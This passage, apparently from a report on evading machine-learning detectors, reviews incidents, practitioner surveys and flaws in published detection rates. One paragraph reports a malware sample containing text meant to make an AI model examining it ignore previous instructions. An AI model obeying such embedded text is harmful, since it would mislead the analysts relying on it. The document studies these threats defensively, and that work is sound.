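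Accounts of the result differ. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, the live system did not detect the researchers' emails. The official entry for the flaw, which NIST published in March 2020, says only that an attacker could craft emails that receive better scores, with the goal of delivering them. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) notes that customers commonly use the engine together with another scoring service. An email that scores well with one may still fail with the other. The case is therefore strong evidence that outsiders could learn to manipulate the engine's scores, but weaker evidence about how many malicious emails would have reached an inbox.

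### A fraud with real victims

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) lists three cases in which real adversaries exploited machine learning systems. In the only case that involves a false negative, attackers evaded a face-recognition system and impersonated victims in financial systems. Mink and colleagues identify the system as that of the Chinese company Ant Group.

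The other two cases had different effects. Attackers poisoned VirusTotal's malware detection so that it flagged harmless files. Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was not a detector, to post abuse.

A fraud like the one with face recognition tends to be discovered because somebody loses money and looks for the cause. When a spam filter misses a message, the recipient usually just deletes it. Incident collections therefore probably overrepresent costly false negatives.

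### Disguises written by language models

In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) described a phishing campaign whose code hid its purpose behind business vocabulary and had probably been written by a language model. Part of the evidence was an assessment from Microsoft's own AI product, Security Copilot, that the code was "not something a human would typically write from scratch". The suspicion is reasonable, but a person using an ordinary code generator can also produce long and useless code. Microsoft detected and blocked the campaign, so this was an attempt at evasion and not a known false negative.

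Two pages that Google published on the same day in November 2025 differ in tone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that adversaries were deploying AI-enabled malware in active operations, including tools that change their behaviour while running. Google's short summary of the report (2025) describes adversaries as "experimenting" and mentions malware that changes its own code to evade detection systems. Both descriptions can be true of a few early cases, but someone who read only the full report might expect many.

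Google Threat Intelligence Group's next update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covers the last quarter of 2025. It describes growing use of AI and productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development, and refers to "early indicators and offensive proofs of concept".

Language models could increase false negatives even if they are no better than people at disguising malware, because they could let an adversary produce more versions of a program, and each version is another chance to get past a detector. Testing this would require comparing how often detectors miss malware written with and without a language model.

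Some adversaries have also begun to target AI systems directly. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample containing text written to make any AI model examining it ignore previous instructions. The text failed against the models the researchers tried, and the sample looked like an isolated component or an experiment. Eli Smadja, a research manager at Check Point, called the attempt "naive" in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, but expected such methods to improve.

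PromptRiskDB's *Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection* lists this case as an incident by an unknown adversary. So the ATLAS categories depend on who attacked, not on whether the attack worked. A count of incidents alone would include this failed attempt and omit the Cylance exercise, in which a commercial product missed roughly 345 malicious files.

### Why incidents cannot be turned into a rate

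Most of these accounts come from companies that sell security. The page with Google's November report has a link for requesting a product demonstration. A firm that defeats a well-known product gains a reputation, and a firm that blocks an unusual attack can advertise its detector. Proofpoint, however, had reason to play down the importance of one engine. These interests affect which cases companies publish, though they do not make the accounts false. A campaign disguised by a language model makes a better story than a cropped logo, although tricks like cropping were common among the 100 phishing pages in the previous section.

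Independent incident collections do not solve the problem. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) compared nine of them in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, with figures updated to July 2026. By their count, the smallest, the ATLAS case studies, had 31 entries, while the OECD's collection had more than 16,600. Much of the difference arises because several collections also include unethical uses of AI with no attacker. Most collections rely on press articles instead of reports from the affected organisations.

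Bieringer and colleagues propose a stricter definition, in which an AI security incident must affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and lead to harm, such as injury or damage to property. Of the cases above, only the face-recognition fraud clearly qualifies. The Cylance weakness would count as a vulnerability. They note that one vulnerability can cause several incidents, but we don't know how many this one caused.

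They expect first-party reports to become more common as laws such as the EU's AI Act require them. But the reporting duty they cite applies to providers of general-purpose AI, so most makers of spam filters or malware detectors will probably not have to report.

### Asking practitioners

Surveys could in principle supply the missing attack rate, because researchers can also question people who have seen no attack. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues followed with two questionnaires, one for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and a larger one for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Mink and colleagues conducted long interviews to find out why companies rarely defend their models.

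| Study | Sample | Selection | Result on evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar, 2020 | 28 organisations | Fairly mature users of machine learning; no start-ups | 2 named it as the attack that would affect them most |
| Grosse, 2022 | 139 practitioners | Unpaid; personal contacts and online communities | 3 described a case |
| Grosse, 2023 | 271 practitioners | Unpaid; personal contacts, social media and online communities | 34.6% gave outsiders the access needed for a black-box attack |
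| Mink, 2023 | 21 data scientists and engineers | Freelancers, paid $89 each | None monitored models for attacks |

None of these studies used a random sample, and only some participants worked on detectors. Kumar and colleagues spoke to ten cybersecurity organisations. About 11% of participants in the 2022 questionnaire worked in IT security, and about 14% in the 2023 questionnaire worked in cybersecurity.

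Kumar and colleagues gave each organisation a list of eleven attacks and asked which would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose model theft. The published counts add up to 29, one too many, but this hardly affects the ranking. The researchers suspected that poisoning came first partly because Tay was so well known, so the ranking may reflect publicity as well as risk.

In the 2022 questionnaire, 24 of the 139 participants (17.3%) said that somebody had circumvented their AI systems, but only three of them described evasion. Of the other descriptions, nine were empty or too vague to classify, six concerned data breaches, four concerned ordinary security problems such as stolen computing power, and two described poisoning. Two of the three evasion descriptions were about image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants themselves doubted that anybody had caused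 these on purpose. The third was about job seekers who sent spam to improve their chances, and it is the only fairly clear case of evasion, or 0.7% of the sample.

### Is the threat small?

Many practitioners who considered evasion irrelevant gave reasons specific to their work. In 11 replies to the 2022 questionnaire, they said an attacker could not reach the model's input data. In 10 they referred to how the model was used, and in 7 they doubted that anyone would have a motive. Spammers, for example, pose little threat to a model that predicts when a factory's own machines will fail.

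In the 2023 questionnaire, Grosse and colleagues asked what outsiders could do with each participant's system. Of the participants, 36.5% allowed no queries, another 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, about 29% allowed more, and the rest did not answer. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box attack. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this limited exposure may help explain why researchers have found few incidents.

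They also compared these limits with 11 published black-box attacks. Eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, so they would fail against a system that allows fewer than 100. But McFadden and colleagues' attack on Android malware detectors used at most 20 queries, so a limit just below 100 would not have stopped it.

These averages are of little use for judging detectors, which can't avoid a kind of exposure that is unusual for AI systems in general. A spam filter has to process email from strangers, and an antivirus program has to examine files that criminals wrote. In the 2022 questionnaire, the 15 participants from IT security companies rated evasion as more relevant than the other participants did (p = 0.02), though this was one of several comparisons.

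Practitioners may also worry about evasion without calling it an attack on machine learning. One security analyst told Kumar and colleagues, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware", and said that attacks on machine learning looked futuristic. Yet phishing emails and malware often do damage because a detector missed them. If the analyst's filter uses machine learning, some of the spearphishing and malware may be evading it.

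### Does it go unseen?

Mink and colleagues found that only one of their 21 participants had tested a model against attacks before releasing it. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning. Several tracked their models' accuracy over time, which might reveal an attack that lowers overall performance but probably not a subtle evasion.

Some participants also misjudged their exposure. One offered customers access to a model over the internet, so a customer could have tried altered inputs directly, but the participant believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to mislead the model. Some of the 11 replies in the 2022 questionnaire that ruled out access may rest on the same mistake.

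People can also see an evasion and mistake it for something else. One participant in the 2022 questionnaire had watched users test comments against abuse and spam detectors and share what they learned to help one another get past the filters. This is a query attack on a detector, but the participant mentioned it when asked about membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), based on 15 interviews at European start-ups, found similar confusion. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) recount in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* that the interviewees often did not separate attacks on models from other security problems.

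However, a lack of monitoring shows that practitioners would miss an attack, but not that any took place. Most of Mink and colleagues' participants built models for purposes such as sales forecasts or property valuations, and none described a spam, malware or fraud detector. The one who worked on defence intelligence said of attacks on models, "we see it all the time". This is one person's account, but adversaries have more to gain in that field.

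The 2022 questionnaire cannot separate the two explanations. One clear evasion among 139 people is what one would expect if 0.7% of them had been attacked and all had noticed, or if 7% had been attacked and one in ten had noticed. Choosing between these possibilities requires knowing how often practitioners notice attacks. Grosse and colleagues asked about this in 2023, on a scale from 1 to 100, but could not use the answers, which clustered around 50 in a way that suggested guessing.

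Kakkad and colleagues' own survey adds little. They questioned 12 professionals, recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni site, and reported that those with a security background were more concerned about attacks. They ran six tests, and only the link between concern and an educational background in privacy would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Even a firm link between security background and concern would not show whether security training helps people recognise real attacks or makes them worry about unlikely ones.

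The low ranking of evasion seems largely justified for machine learning as a whole, because many models never receive input from outsiders. The surveys don't show whether it is also justified for detectors. A more useful survey would ask operators of spam filters, malware detectors and fraud detectors how many malicious inputs they later found among those their systems had passed.

### Flaws in published tests

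Without reliable figures from practice, an operator may turn to the detection rates in research papers. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers published at leading security conferences over ten years for ten common flaws in method, and found at least three in every paper. Several of these flaws can make a detector look better than it is, even before an adversary reacts to it.

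Wrong labels can hide false negatives. Researchers often use VirusTotal's results to decide which test files are malicious. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 malicious files, of which existing antivirus engines recognise 900. The researchers label the other 100 legitimate. If a new detector catches 855 of the 900 and 10 of the 100, its measured detection rate is 95%, but its true rate is 86.5%. The 10 mislabelled files it caught are counted as false positives. Arp and colleagues recommend checking false positives or a random sample by hand.

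Researchers can also inflate a result by using the test data to choose a detector's settings. Suppose they try 20 settings, each of which would really catch 90% of malware, on a test set of 100 malicious files. If the errors are independent, the best result will average about 95% by chance. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the settings on a separate set of files.

Arp and colleagues also criticise papers that compare a complex detector only with similar ones, or not at all. A simple method might perform as well and be easier to understand and less demanding to run.

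A detection rate from a paper that does not address these flaws is more likely to be too high than too low. The same flaw may change one result greatly and another hardly at all, so it would be wrong to subtract a fixed amount from every published rate. Arp and colleagues present their study as a call for better methods, not an accusation against particular researchers.

Arp and colleagues found spurious correlations, in which a detector learns an accidental feature of the data, in 20% of the papers they reviewed. In their example, an intrusion detector trained on attacks that come mostly from one region of a network may learn to recognise the addresses instead of the attacks. If it catches 95% of attacks in a test, but 60 of those percentage points depend on the address alone, it will catch only 35% of the same attacks when intruders launch them from elsewhere.
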